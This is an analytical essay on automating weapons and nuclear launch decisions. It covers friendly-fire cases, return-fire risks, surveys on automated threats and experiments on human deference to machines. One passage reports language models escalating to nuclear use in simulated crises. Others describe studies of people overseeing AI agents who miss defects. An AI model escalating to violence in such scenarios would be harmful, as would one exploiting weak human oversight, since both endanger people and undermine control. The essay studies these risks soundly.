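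The two shootdowns are good evidence against default-to-launch when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, but weaker evidence that people would have done better. The coordination centre was meant to check the batteries, and according to the official account it made the same mistake. Crews may also have lost the skill to step in. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles had weakened their awareness of other air traffic. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would need the automatic design.

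### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system could track many aircraft at once and automate much of the sequence from tracking to firing, but that day people chose the target and decided to fire.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records 7 minutes and 5 seconds between first detection and decision. Captain Will Rogers heard of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided. Because he was also fighting Iranian gunboats, he effectively had less than a minute to decide.

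Aegis recorded accurate data, which showed an airliner climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. But a sailor reported that it was descending towards the ship, and the officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking his console. Another operator had reported a transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had left his equipment set to listen near the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off, and it may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground.

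The displays made such mistakes more likely. The ship's large screens could not show altitude. *Machine Failing* recalls that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare readings from different moments and do the subtraction themselves. Nobody has settled what caused the error. According to a later reconstruction, the software was more directly at fault, because Aegis gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew and gave the old number to an American jet that was coming in to land. The official inquiry had ruled out a related kind of track mix-up and suggested that the sailor might have read out the shrinking range as altitude.

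Two senior reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not decided the outcome. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal".

Rogers, not a machine, made the final decision to fire from the Vincennes, and the case shows that human control gives limited protection when the person deciding depends on hurried reports. An automatic trigger that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner. But standing instructions labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a trigger could just as easily have been set to fire at any such aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings. Rogers had permission to shoot at 20 miles but waited until the airliner was about nine miles away.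 A trigger set to 20 miles would have fired earlier.

### From a shell's path to return fire

Counter-battery fire is artillery fire at the enemy's guns, mortars or rocket launchers. It usually starts with a radar that sweeps a beam just above the horizon. When a shell crosses the beam, the radar tracks it for a few seconds, and a computer fits a curve to its path, allowing for gravity and air resistance. The computer extends the curve backwards to find the launch point and forwards to find where the shell will land.

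The radar then sends the launch point to a fire direction centre. Software there checks the launch point against lists of friendly units and protected places, selects a gun within range and works out how to aim it. An officer normally approves the mission before the gun fires.

Modern systems automate every step up to computing the launch point, and software handles most of the later steps. The main step that armies still leave to a person is approving return fire. They could remove it without new technology, because a commander can approve return fire in advance against anything that shoots from a given area, which is a small-scale form of pre-delegation.

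The computed launch point is never exact. If the radar's measurement of the shell's direction is off by one degree and the computer traces the path back over three kilometres of ground, the launch point shifts sideways by about 52 metres. Hills add to the error, because the calculation depends on the height of the ground where the path meets it. Better radar and maps reduce these errors.

A launcher that moves is harder to hit. Suppose that return fire lands three minutes after the first shot and that the launcher drives off after one minute at 30 kilometres an hour. The launcher is a kilometre away when the shells land, and they hit whatever is near the place it fired from. Automating the approval helps by saving time, but it also removes the person who might have asked whether anyone else was nearby.

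An enemy can exploit a fixed rule deliberately. A crew can fire one mortar bomb from beside a school and leave, so that the return fire kills children and the other side gets the blame. Or it can fire a cheap mortar to draw shells away from the real battery, or to make hidden guns reveal themselves. In each case the radar correctly reports where the shot came from, and a more accurate launch point would only bring the return fire closer to the spot the enemy chose.

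The closeness of fighters to civilians led to one of the worst known accidents with return fire. On 18 April 1996, Israeli artillery responding to Hezbollah mortar fire hit a United Nations compound at Qana, in southern Lebanon, where hundreds of civilians were sheltering. More than 100 died. Israel blamed faulty target data, while the United Nations' military adviser thought gross technical or procedural errors were unlikely to explain it. People ordered that fire, so it isn't evidence about automatic triggers themselves, but an automatic trigger would depend just as much on its list of protected places.

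### Weapons that home on a radar

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, was designed to attack radars without a person approving each target. Its operators choose the area, the time and the library of radar signals it searches for. They launch it towards the area, where it can circle for hours. When its receiver picks up a signal that matches one in the library, it dives at the source. If the radar switches off, it can go back to circling. A later relative, the Harop, sends video to an operator who can pick the target or call off the attack.

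A radar signal is fairly good evidence of a military target, because few civilians own an air defence radar, but it doesn't show whose radar it is. *Machine Failing* recounts that on 25 March 2003 a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile battery and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. A munition with only Iraqi radars in its target library might have avoided the pilot's mistake. That safeguard would be much weaker in Ukraine, where both armies use the Soviet-designed S-300 air defence system.

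The radars that warn of nuclear attack are a more worrying target. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir. People planned that strike, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but in a nuclear crisis the loss of a radar could look like the start of an attack. Leaving these radars' signals out of a loitering munition's target library would prevent the munition from choosing to attack one by itself, provided that its programmers knew all the signals.

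### Kuwait in March 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced both kinds of error within two days. On 1 March an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. According to the Army report described in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), radar did not detect the drone, no alarm sounded, and "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. A surviving officer has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

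The next day, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait while Iranian drones were entering its airspace. All the crew members parachuted to safety. Congressional Research Service data reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) list the losses as friendly fire. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles. If so, a trained pilot, rather than an automatic air defence system, mistook three large allied jets for attackers.

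NDTV notes that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the previous day's attack. The Vincennes shootdown also followed an earlier attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate Stark, which never fired a shot, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first, and 14 months after the attack the Vincennes shot down an airliner. Two such sequences don't prove a cause, but people have strong reasons to lower their threshold for firing after a missed attack. An automated system won't lower its threshold out of fear, but its owners may lower it by changing the settings.

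Drones make both errors harder to avoid. A small drone flies low and slowly, and its radar echo may be no stronger than a large bird's. Defenders may also have their own drones in the same air. In Ukraine, both armies have lost many drones to their own side's jamming, though this kills nobody directly. By 2025 some Ukrainian interceptor drones could steer themselves through the last seconds of an attack, but a pilot still chose the target.

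### Whether frequent use corrects errors

It might take 15,000 years of real alarms to show that a nuclear trigger is reliable, but conventional systems can produce useful figures in a month. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of one in 20,500. If the two were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. That range is wide, but each campaign narrows it. Showing that an improved Patriot does better than one in 20,500 would take about 61,500 flights without a shootdown, one and a half times the number flown in that war.

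The error rate depends heavily on whether the same two errors are measured against shots fired or friendly aircraft observed. Hawley counts two friendly-fire cases in 11 engagements, or 18%. *Machine Failing* counts three in 12 because it includes the F-16, which Patriot did not shoot at. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, two mistaken shots would be a rate of one in a million, but those shots still killed three people within a month.

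Measuring an error also does not ensure that anyone fixes it. The coded query system had performed poorly in many training exercises before 2003, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to repair it. The standby order was a real correction, made within days of the Tornado being shot down, but it failed in an unforeseen way. The full inquiry took much longer, 12 months according to the *Twenty-First Report* of the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, with delays over a study of the transponder and over American technical data.

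After the Vincennes inquiry, officials promised better displays for the most important information and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In December 2024 the Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet's crew survived. One more accident in 36 years could still be consistent with a large improvement, but nobody outside the Navy knows how many aircraft Aegis crews correctly left alone.

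Past figures can mislead when conditions change. Patriot's designers expected many missiles, but in use the system encountered 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. A crew that has adjusted to those conditions may next face waves of cheap drones. Still, a military that records its alarms and mistakes can learn things about these systems that no nuclear power can learn about a nuclear trigger, and the record is good enough to support automatic fire at incoming munitions. There is much less evidence about return fire, because armies rarely publish whom their shells hit.

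### How a small error could spread

We can learn little about escalation from most of the accidents above, because the victims were allies. Britain was never going to attack a Patriot battery in retaliation for the loss of its Tornado. The Vincennes shootdown is the best test, and Iran did not respond with a major attack on American forces. In an August 1988 statement, the White House called the shootdown a result of the Iran-Iraq war, which it hoped was "on the verge of settlement" (Reagan Library, 1988). Iran was exhausted and accepted a ceasefire resolution two weeks after the shootdown. A government at the start of a war, with its forces intact, might have behaved differently.

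The Americans had also made restraint harder by getting the facts wrong. Crowe first said that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the inquiry later contradicted both claims. An automatic response could leave a government in a worse position, because it may have to explain a strike before it knows why its own system fired.

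Return fire carries the greatest risk of a chain reaction, because one side's response can be the other side's trigger. Suppose a false alarm causes one volley, and each volley has a 95% chance of setting off another from the other side. The exchange then lasts 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 20 volleys on average. If only one side puts an officer in charge, who answers half of the volleys that land on his troops, while the other side's system still answers 95%, an exchange started by the automatic side lasts about three volleys on average.

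In reality the chances would change as the exchange went on. Guns run out of shells and launchers drive away, which shortens the exchange. Deaths make commanders angrier and bring in larger weapons, which may prolong it or shift it to airfields and headquarters. Governments can usually telephone each other before it reaches that point, as long as a person on each side still has the authority to stop the guns.

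## Survey experiments on the credibility of automatic threats

The case for an automatic nuclear response depends on an adversary believing a machine's threat more readily than a leader's. No real crisis has tested this. Schwartz and Horowitz tested it with three surveys, in which members of the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) read about an imaginary crisis, then said what they expected to happen and what they would support. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, so they couldn't fit them to the results.

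### A Russian threat over Estonia

The crisis takes place in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Respondents first read an ambiguous threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

They then read a version with an explicit threat that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against its forces in Estonia. In one form of this threat, people keep control of the weapons, while in the other, Russia's artificial intelligence systems launch them automatically if its early-warning sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both forms, British and American intelligence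 agencies have confirmed Putin's order. The automated form also states that the system is switched on.

In the main questions, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, which measures the threat's credibility. They rated their support for Britain joining such strikes on a seven-point scale, which measures the threat's effectiveness. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line.

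The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the public, and the second, in February 2024, had about 1,060. The third, in October 2024, had 117 MPs. The first survey stated that a computer, "rather than Putin", would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the other two because they thought it might exaggerate the effect, since a real system could have an override.

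Everyone in the public surveys read the ambiguous threat first. Half were then randomly assigned to read the explicit threat with human control, and the other half read the one with automation. The surveys therefore compare ambiguous and explicit threats within-subject, using two answers from the same person, and compare human control and automation between-subjects, using answers from different groups. Splitting the 117 MPs would have left fewer than 60 in each group, so every MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

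A within-subject comparison is more precise because it compares the same MP's answers to different versions, so it isn't affected by some MPs being more hawkish than others. But respondents can see what has changed between the versions, and they may give the answer they think the researchers want or repeat their first answer to seem consistent. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found neither problem to be serious. The ambiguous threat also always came first, so the order may explain some of the gap between ambiguous and explicit threats.

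### What the public believed

After the ambiguous threat in the first survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for the strikes fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by a further 12.3 percentage points compared with an explicit threat under human control. It also nearly doubled the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the line, from 10.9% to 20%. Overall support for crossing it was 47% under human control and 42% under automation, a much smaller difference, so automation seems to have strengthened existing opposition at least as much as it created new opposition.

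The second survey again found that automation made the threat more credible, even without the sentence saying that the computer had the final say. The effect on willingness to cross the line was in the same direction, but too imprecise to rule out chance. The public evidence that automation makes a threat more believable is therefore good, but the evidence that it makes people back down is weaker.

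Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to provoke a backlash, but respondents who read the automated threat were not significantly more likely to see Russia as dangerous, to want higher military spending or to oppose nuclear disarmament. This may be because any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed answers close to the end of the scale.

### The fear of an accident

Automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental launch by over 13 points in the first survey. Americans show a similar concern about conventional weapons. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depend significantly on how prone to error people think these weapons are compared with human-operated ones.

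Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear may help the country making the threat, because a frightened target could back down to avoid an accident. That reasoning holds only if backing down makes an accident less likely. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the extra risk that comes from crossing the line deters the target. In the experiment, automation added 12.3 points to the risk of crossing the line and over 13 points to the risk of staying behind it, so the extra risk did not grow.

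A respondent could still sensibly back down if he expected Russia to switch the machine off after the crisis. Or he may have reacted to the general danger without separating the two risks. The figures are averages of answers to separate questions, and few people compare such answers carefully. Either way, if a government used a machine to win a crisis and then left it running, its adversary would have had less reason to back down.

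### Why MPs gave way without believing more

The MPs' average answers were as follows.

| Measure | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, human control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Resistance to crossing the line, seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed what MPs expected. An explicit threat under human control raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about four points, and automating the threat added about half a point. Neither that addition nor the increase in accident risk was statistically significant.

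MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. If automation had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Nine points is a net change of ten or eleven MPs. The average on the full seven-point scale moved by only 0.18, so a fairly small shift by MPs near the middle could account for much of the result.

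One of the two explanations Schwartz and Horowitz offer is that MPs gave the same best guess for both threats but felt less sure of it for the machine, because it is unfamiliar and can't be bargained with. They compare this to Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is safer because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

Uncertainty of this kind doesn't change an ordinary calculation of expected harm. An MP who is sure the chance is 39% and one who is torn equally between 9% and 69% face the same overall chance. But many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, so the explanation is psychologically plausible. The comparison with Pascal's Wager supports it less, because if nuclear war counts as an infinite loss, a 38.5% chance of it under human control is already reason enough to back down, and the machine adds no further reason. The MPs' survey had room for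 only a few questions, on credibility, effectiveness and accidents, so it can't show whether they felt less certain.

The other explanation is that MPs thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, in *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), did find that public preferences can affect policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use. But this explanation depends on voters being more forgiving when the threat is automated, and only the first public survey found a significant fall in voters' own willingness to cross the line.

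A third possibility is that MPs expected an automated attack to be worse, but not more likely. They estimated the chance that at least one nuclear weapon would be used. An MP who thought Putin might stop after one explosion but a machine might keep firing could give the same percentage for both and still fear the machine more.

The result could also be due to chance. Automation had a significant effect on MPs on only one of three measures. If it had no effect on any of them and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about 6%. Repeating the survey with more politicians, and asking them how sure they were, would help to settle this.

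It is also unclear why the public, but not MPs, found the automated threat more credible. The softer wording can't be the whole reason, because the second public survey also used it and the effect remained. MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better, though Schwartz and Horowitz admit that the average MP is far from an expert. The difference in design may also matter, since MPs answered about both threats and may have wanted to be consistent. The gap is unusual. In a review of 162 paired experiments, Joshua Kertzer found that politicians and other elites responded in the same direction as the public in over 98% of cases, and by a similar amount in almost 90%.

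### How much credibility automation buys

The effect is about 12 or 13 points for the public and about half a point for MPs. In the War on the Rocks article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call the changes of 9 to 13 points across their main results "meaningful but modest" and accept that automation is far from a panacea for coercion. The MPs' answers deserve more weight when judging how a government would react, because politicians are closer to such decisions, but the sample of MPs was much smaller.

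Even the larger gain would affect few decisions. Under the deterrence cut-off given earlier, raising the perceived chance of retaliation from 50% to 62% stops only adversaries who value success at between 1 and about 1.6 times the harm they would suffer. The added fear of accidents, which this calculation omits, would reduce the number further.

The surveys also stated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, which removed an important source of doubt. A real government would have to prove this to an adversary, who would know that it might be bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that states are very unlikely to share the program's source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. If a target thought there was only a 20% chance that the system was on, and treated the threat as an ordinary one if it was off, a gain of 12.3 points would shrink to about 2.5.

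A government could make its claim more believable by testing the system where others can see, or by staking its leader's reputation on public statements. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a claim would be more credible from an autocrat who distrusts his own military, or from a leader who is losing a war and needs a gamble to save himself. The surveys tested none of this. They also can't show how the effect weakens as doubt grows, because every respondent who read the automated threat also read that it was confirmed.

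Putin also threatens in the scenario to use nuclear weapons first, in reply to a conventional attack, to protect a conquest, rather than to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Sceptics of nuclear coercion find this kind of threat the least believable, so a machine has more room to increase its credibility. An adversary who already thought retaliation for a nuclear attack 90% likely could raise his estimate by at most 10 percentage points.

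But nothing in the scenario suggested that Putin might be dead or unable to reach his forces. The surveys therefore don't measure how much credibility a machine could add by compensating for a fragile command system, as Perimeter was meant to do.

Finally, nobody who took part faced the consequences of their decision. The MPs had no intelligence briefing, no allies to consult and no cities at risk, and most MPs would have no part in ordering a strike. Real leaders might be more frightened than survey respondents. They might also look for ways around the machine that the survey didn't offer, such as attacking its sensors or helping Estonia with forces that wouldn't trigger it. The results come from one country facing one adversary with a history of nuclear threats, so they may not hold for, say, a Chinese threat to the United States.

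### Related experiments

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Most related experiments measure whether people approve of their own side using autonomous weapons. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three surveys of Americans on how a weapon's autonomy affects support for using force, trust in the system and blame for mistakes that kill civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026), which reports a cross-national experiment, criticises earlier work for relying almost entirely on American respondents and often on "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval. These results may help predict whether a democracy would tolerate an automatic weapon, but they don't show whether an enemy would find it a credible threat.

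*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) studies credibility directly, but in simulated nuclear crises played by language models rather than people. When two copies of Anthropic's Claude played each other, both were highly credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. The paper concludes that credibility can encourage aggression as well as deter it, but comparing this game with those between copies of other models gives that conclusion weak support. Two copies of Google's Gemini, with low credibility, reached nuclear use on the first turn, while two highly credible copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it on the sixth and played on for 40 turns. Because there is only one example of each pairing, any of these differences could come from the models themselves.

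*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites the British surveys as evidence that people see automation as a way for a state to commit itself. It proposes automating costly displays of resolve, which would be much less dangerous than automating a nuclear launch. A state could commit in advance, by law or by algorithm, to take these steps under certain conditions, while humans would still decide whether to fight. An algorithm might issue warnings that set off expensive preparations, or even use up ammunition without hurting anyone. A false alarm would waste money and might frighten the other side, but it would not fire a nuclear weapon. The British surveys can't show how well this would deter, because the machine in their scenario controlled the nuclear launch.

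## Experiments on whether people correct a mistaken machine

A person who controls the launch decision can still order a false launch if they believe a mistaken machine. Human control protects the never side of the dilemma only when somebody notices the error and acts on it in time. Stanislav Petrov did so in 1983, but the Patriot crews of 2003 did not. Researchers have measured how often people catch and correct such errors, but mostly by giving students and members of the public much simpler tasks than judging a missile warning.

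### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, undue distrust or "algorithm aversion", is to reject a machine's output in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

When a machine reports an attack, people who trust it too much may retaliate against a false alarm, which violates the "never" requirement, while people who trust it too little may fail to respond to a real attack, which violates the "always" requirement. When it reports no attack, too much trust can lead people to miss a real one, and too little can lead them to retaliate when there was none.

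| What the machine reports | If the person trusts it | If the person distrusts it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that isn't happening | False launch | No launch |
| A real attack | Retaliation | No retaliation |
| Nothing, during a real attack | No retaliation | Retaliation, if he has other evidence |
| Nothing, when there is no attack | No launch | False launch, if other evidence misleads him |

The Vincennes shootdown of 1988 resembles the last row. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) class it as algorithm aversion in *What is Human in Judgment?* because, by their account, the crew rejected the Aegis system's correct output. But the officer advising the captain hadn't checked his console, so he may have missed the data rather than distrusted it.

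### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could keep or change their own.

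Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The estimated chance of changing it after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI before they learn its limits. People who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

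These figures measure how often people defer to advice, including when they rightly drop a wrong answer after good advice. They therefore don't show how often people accept a machine's error.

Kahn and colleagues measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these rounds, and the comparison group in 9.0%. When the analysis included only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores and other differences, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

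Even these figures may be too low. The paper describes selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but its totals suggest otherwise. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials would have had AI advice of any kind. The paper counts 516, so its total seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet and he had no reason to switch. If practice scores (77% for cadets, 52% for the public) are a rough guide to how often first answers were right, cadets gave up a correct answer about 10% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, compared with about 35% for the public.

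The same problem affects the paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. A cadet who answered correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept his own would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. The finding that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to bias is therefore doubtful.

The cadets' advantage looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. They had more training in AI, but they also did better during practice and took the survey three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

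### Advice about killing

People deferred to the machine far more in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to remember which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

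When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about firing 61.9% of the time. Their first identifications were right in 72.1% of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Reversing 58.3% of identifications at random would have lowered accuracy to about 46%, so participants still used some judgement about which ones to reverse.

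"Overtrust" may be too harsh a word. Participants didn't know that the robot was guessing, and nobody told them during the task whether they had been right. A person who is right 72% of the time should switch if he thinks an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. The experiment does show how little a person can do without a way to check the machine. Participants who changed their answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs (49 against 66 on a 100-point scale). Participants were also less likely to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which slightly favours the never side.

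People may defer to any adviser, human or machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command exercise. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of those with a robot and 48% of those with a human changed their answer. When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again.

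The dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets weren't failing to catch a mistake. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people would resist a false alarm more if a human deputy passed it on than if it appeared on a screen.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

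People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss at least 40% of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. It cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

Machines that rarely fail create a similar problem for the people supervising them. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, an earlier experiment found that people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, but even then did worse than people who did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on pilots and other operators, reports that people can't sustain attention efficiently for hours, and that those who work with extremely reliable systems underestimate the chance of an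 error.

For a warning officer, the effect depends on which events are rare. If five crews had equally shared NORAD's roughly 143 possible threats a year, each would have handled about 29, all of them false. Crews with that much practice in rejecting alarms might dismiss a real attack.

Now suppose engineers add a machine that filters out nearly everything and passes on one false alarm every 10 years. Each crew would see one in 50 years, which is longer than a career. That alarm would probably look convincing, because it had got past a very good filter. A better filter leaves people fewer false alarms to stop, but it probably also raises the share they fail to stop. If the filter cuts false alarms from 10 a year to one, and the human failure rate rises from 2% to 20%, the number of false launches stays the same.

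Practice with artificial cases can help people find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with known answers and feedback to 250 real ones raised the share of Ts that students found in the real trials, with hardly any more false reports. But the benefit depended on the targets in the added trials resembling the real ones. A drill can prepare officers for another faulty chip, but the false alarm caused by the moon at Thule didn't resemble any fault they had seen.

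Many airports put fictitious weapons into the X-ray images that screeners see at work. A nuclear command could hardly copy this, because a simulated attack on a live display caused the false alarm at NORAD in November 1979. Officers would have to practise on separate equipment, where they would know they were being tested.

Other remedies have had less success. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which making people wait before answering didn't remove the effect. Having two people search the same image helped in some studies but not in others, which is a reason for caution about relying on a second officer, at least if he looks at the same display.

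### Error rates, time pressure, explanations and confidence

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of about 70% to 75% reliability, below which an aid may lead to more errors than having no aid. It also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. But in the experiments of *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, boxes marking the supposed position of a hidden letter helped people find it even when only half the boxes were correct. The letters were hard to find but easy to confirm, so a wrong box did little harm. A missile warning is often the reverse, since an alarm draws attention at once but may take minutes to check.

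The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds raised switching by about 3 to 4 percentage points, but those rounds both gave participants less time and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the shorter time.

Explanations don't reliably help either. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid called Caskade recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. Participants followed its wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when it was more transparent about its workings and 51.3% of the time when it was less transparent. The difference could easily be chance, since the reported standard errors are compatible with anything from a decrease of about 8 points to an increase of about 26. Participants weren't obeying blindly, because they followed correct recommendations more often than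 wrong ones (75% against 57%).

Better displays can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out a software agent's task and assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks. They were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure, sometimes because their checks were too general to expose them. An officer who says he has checked a warning and is certain may be no more reliable than one who has doubts.

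Claims about how well a machine has been tested can also affect how much people defer to it. The West Point cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" as when told that it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The young civilians hardly responded to the difference. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good judgement, which is fair if the description is true. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the claim of extensive testing made cadets defer more to advice that was no better. The experiment did not test a confidence score that changes from one alarm to the next, which a warning display would be more likely to show.

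### War games with automatic weapons

Experiments on single decisions leave out the adversary, who may respond to the machine's mistake before anyone corrects it, but war games include him. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND described a game about a conventional conflict in which players could choose how much autonomy to give their weapons. They used these settings to signal resolve and commitment, much as a government might raise its alert level. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that he wants to de-escalate.

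This suggests that deterrence conflicts with human override. A player who hands more control to a machine to show resolve also gives up some ability to stop a mistake, and may do so just when the other side is most nervous.

One game can show that such a sequence is possible and that intelligent players may not see it coming, but not how often it would happen. Even if the game were a fair random trial, one escalation would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with any true rate above 5%. To show that automation caused the escalation, researchers would also have to repeat the game with different players and lower automation settings. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong, who led the 2020 report, makes the more modest claim that a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads to insights the players hadn't thought of.

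A second RAND project, which had a different purpose, adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles in small battles (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*). The researchers set how well each vehicle fought, so the results depend partly on their assumptions. Replacing the players with language models would make the game easy to repeat, but as War on the Rocks points out, the data would be about the models, not about people.

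### From the laboratory to the command post

Unlike these participants, a warning officer knows his equipment, can compare sensors, and can telephone the people who run them. Participants in Holbrook's experiment had nothing left to check, whereas at NORAD in 1979 and 1980, checking showed that the alarms were false. If the other sensors are independent and he has time to use them, the officer's error rate is probably closer to the low rates of the West Point cadets, who could compare the aircraft with a guide.

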